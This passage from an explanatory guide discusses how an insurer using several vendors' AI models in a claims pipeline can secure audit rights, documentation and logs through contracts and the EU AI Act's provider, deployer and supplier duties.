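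The contract should settle who may audit the vendor, how often, with what access, and who pays. A large vendor may offer only an independent report that it shows to all its customers. Such a report can be useful, but as a component audit it won't cover the insurer's formats or instructions. The vendor might more readily accept a narrower right to have an expert bound by confidentiality examine the records of one disputed payment.

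A contract binds only the companies that sign it. The insurer has an agreement with H but perhaps none with B beyond the licence for the weights. If C's agent uses another vendor's model, C needs matching terms with that vendor, or the insurer's rights won't extend beyond C. A customer that buys a finished product may avoid some of this work, but it then has less say over the terms. Microsoft's customers avoided some of it when Microsoft's own terms began to cover Claude.

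Contracts can't recover information that nobody recorded. An insurer that wants compensation still has to prove the breach, which would be easier with signed receipts.

### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act requires some of this cooperation. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI in certain regulated products and AI for the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and credit assessment.

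The insurer's pipeline for car repair claims is probably not high-risk, because Annex III's entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the Commission issued draft guidelines on the classification in 2026, so the insurer should check the final version.

If the insurer adapted the pipeline to set health insurance premiums, the high-risk rules would apply. The insurer would be both the system's "provider", because it assembled the system and put it into service under its own name, and its "deployer", because it uses the system. Vendors A, B and D would be supplying models for a high-risk system.

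These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the delay as a general pause.

If the insurer launched the premium system before December 2027, the high-risk rules would apply only after a significant change in its design. The amended Act doesn't specify whether it would count as such a change if a vendor replaced the model behind the planner. Unless vendor A told the insurer about the replacement, the insurer might not know that it had to consider the question.

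### Agreements and documentation from suppliers

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendment added AI models by name to the list of supplies. The duty falls on both sides, so vendor A couldn't simply refuse to discuss the agreement.

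But the article doesn't list particular terms, such as 30 days' notice of a new version, so a vendor could argue that its standard terms already cover everything necessary. The amendment also made breaches punishable by fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for smaller companies. This gives vendors a reason to take the agreement seriously.

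Article 25(2) covers a company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one. If the insurer did this with vendor C's agent, C would have to provide technical documentation, describe known limitations and ways the agent can fail, and allow access for testing. C can avoid this duty by clearly specifying, possibly in a single sentence of its terms, that customers must not change its agent into a high-risk system.

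Article 53 applies to general-purpose models, whether or not the customer's system is high-risk. Its starting date is 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*, so it may already help the insurer with car repair claims. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires a vendor to give companies that build its model into their systems enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. The vendor must keep this information up to date but may protect its trade secrets.

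The minimum contents listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII* include the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, licence, and information about its training and test data. The list doesn't include test results, server logs or advance notice of a new version. Vendors must document their test results and provide them to the AI Office and national authorities on request, but the insurer has no equivalent right under this article.

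The documentation also goes only to the company that builds the model into a system. Vendor C is that company for the model inside its agent, so the insurer would have to get the information from C. Article 25(4) could help with that only if the pipeline were high-risk.

If Vendor B publishes a general-purpose model under an open licence, Article 53 exempts B from preparing the documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. But the open-source exception in Article 25(4) doesn't cover general-purpose models, so B might owe a written agreement to an insurer that downloaded the model's weights without contacting B. If B's model only reads invoices, neither duty is likely to apply.

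### Logs that nobody has to keep

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. The provider must retain the logs that are under its control, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which refers to Article 19 for details. The European Commission's *Article 26* says deployers must also keep the logs under their control, for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Deployers that are financial institutions, which would probably include the insurer, keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

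For the premium system, the insurer would have to keep its own traces and gateway logs. Vendor A controls its server logs but is neither the provider nor the deployer of the high-risk system, so these articles don't require anyone to keep those logs. The insurer might have to store the planner's encrypted reasoning for six months, but the articles don't require A to decrypt it. Only an agreement between the two companies would oblige A to keep its logs or decrypt the reasoning.

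Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and report serious incidents. The insurer would have to inform the authorities of such a risk or incident. It wouldn't have to inform the model vendors, although they might need to know to correct a fault. It would also have to tell applicants that it was using the system to help set their premiums.

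| Duty | Does it reach a model's vendor? | Does it reach the insurer? | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written agreement, Article 25(4) | Yes | Yes, as provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Help with a system that becomes high-risk, Article 25(2) | Only if it supplied the original system and didn't rule out such use | No, the insurer receives the help | 2 December 2027 |
| Documentation for system builders, Article 53 | Yes, with an exception for open models | No, the insurer receives it | 2 August 2025 |
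| Automatic logging and log retention, Articles 12 and 19 | No | Yes, as provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Log retention, monitoring and incident reports, Article 26 | No | Yes, as deployer | 2 December 2027 |

The December 2027 dates are for a system under Annex III, such as the one for health insurance premiums.

The AI Office has exclusive authority over most systems whose model and software come from the same company or group. The insurer combines other companies' models, so a national authority would supervise its pipeline, while the Commission would supervise the vendors of the general-purpose models. If vendor A's planner caused a problem, the national authority might have to ask the Commission for help with that vendor.

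### Guidance from governments

Government guidance can help an operator decide where it needs an agreement, though much of it is still general. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* notes that NIST's voluntary risk management framework recommends auditing a system's design and reliability.

Reid and colleagues offer a more specific approach, though the Australian government has not committed to it. They sort systems by how much governance the agents share. A company that controls every agent in its claims pipeline can set and enforce all the rules itself. When agents from several organisations work under agreed rules, no single organisation can do this. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents.

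Other companies supply the models for the planner, the reader and the reviewer, but the insurer can impose its own rules on all three because it decides what they receive and what happens to their output. The insurer can influence vendor C's agent only through an agreement with C. An agent picked from a public directory might come with no contract or audit rights, so the insurer shouldn't let that agent's assessment affect a payment.
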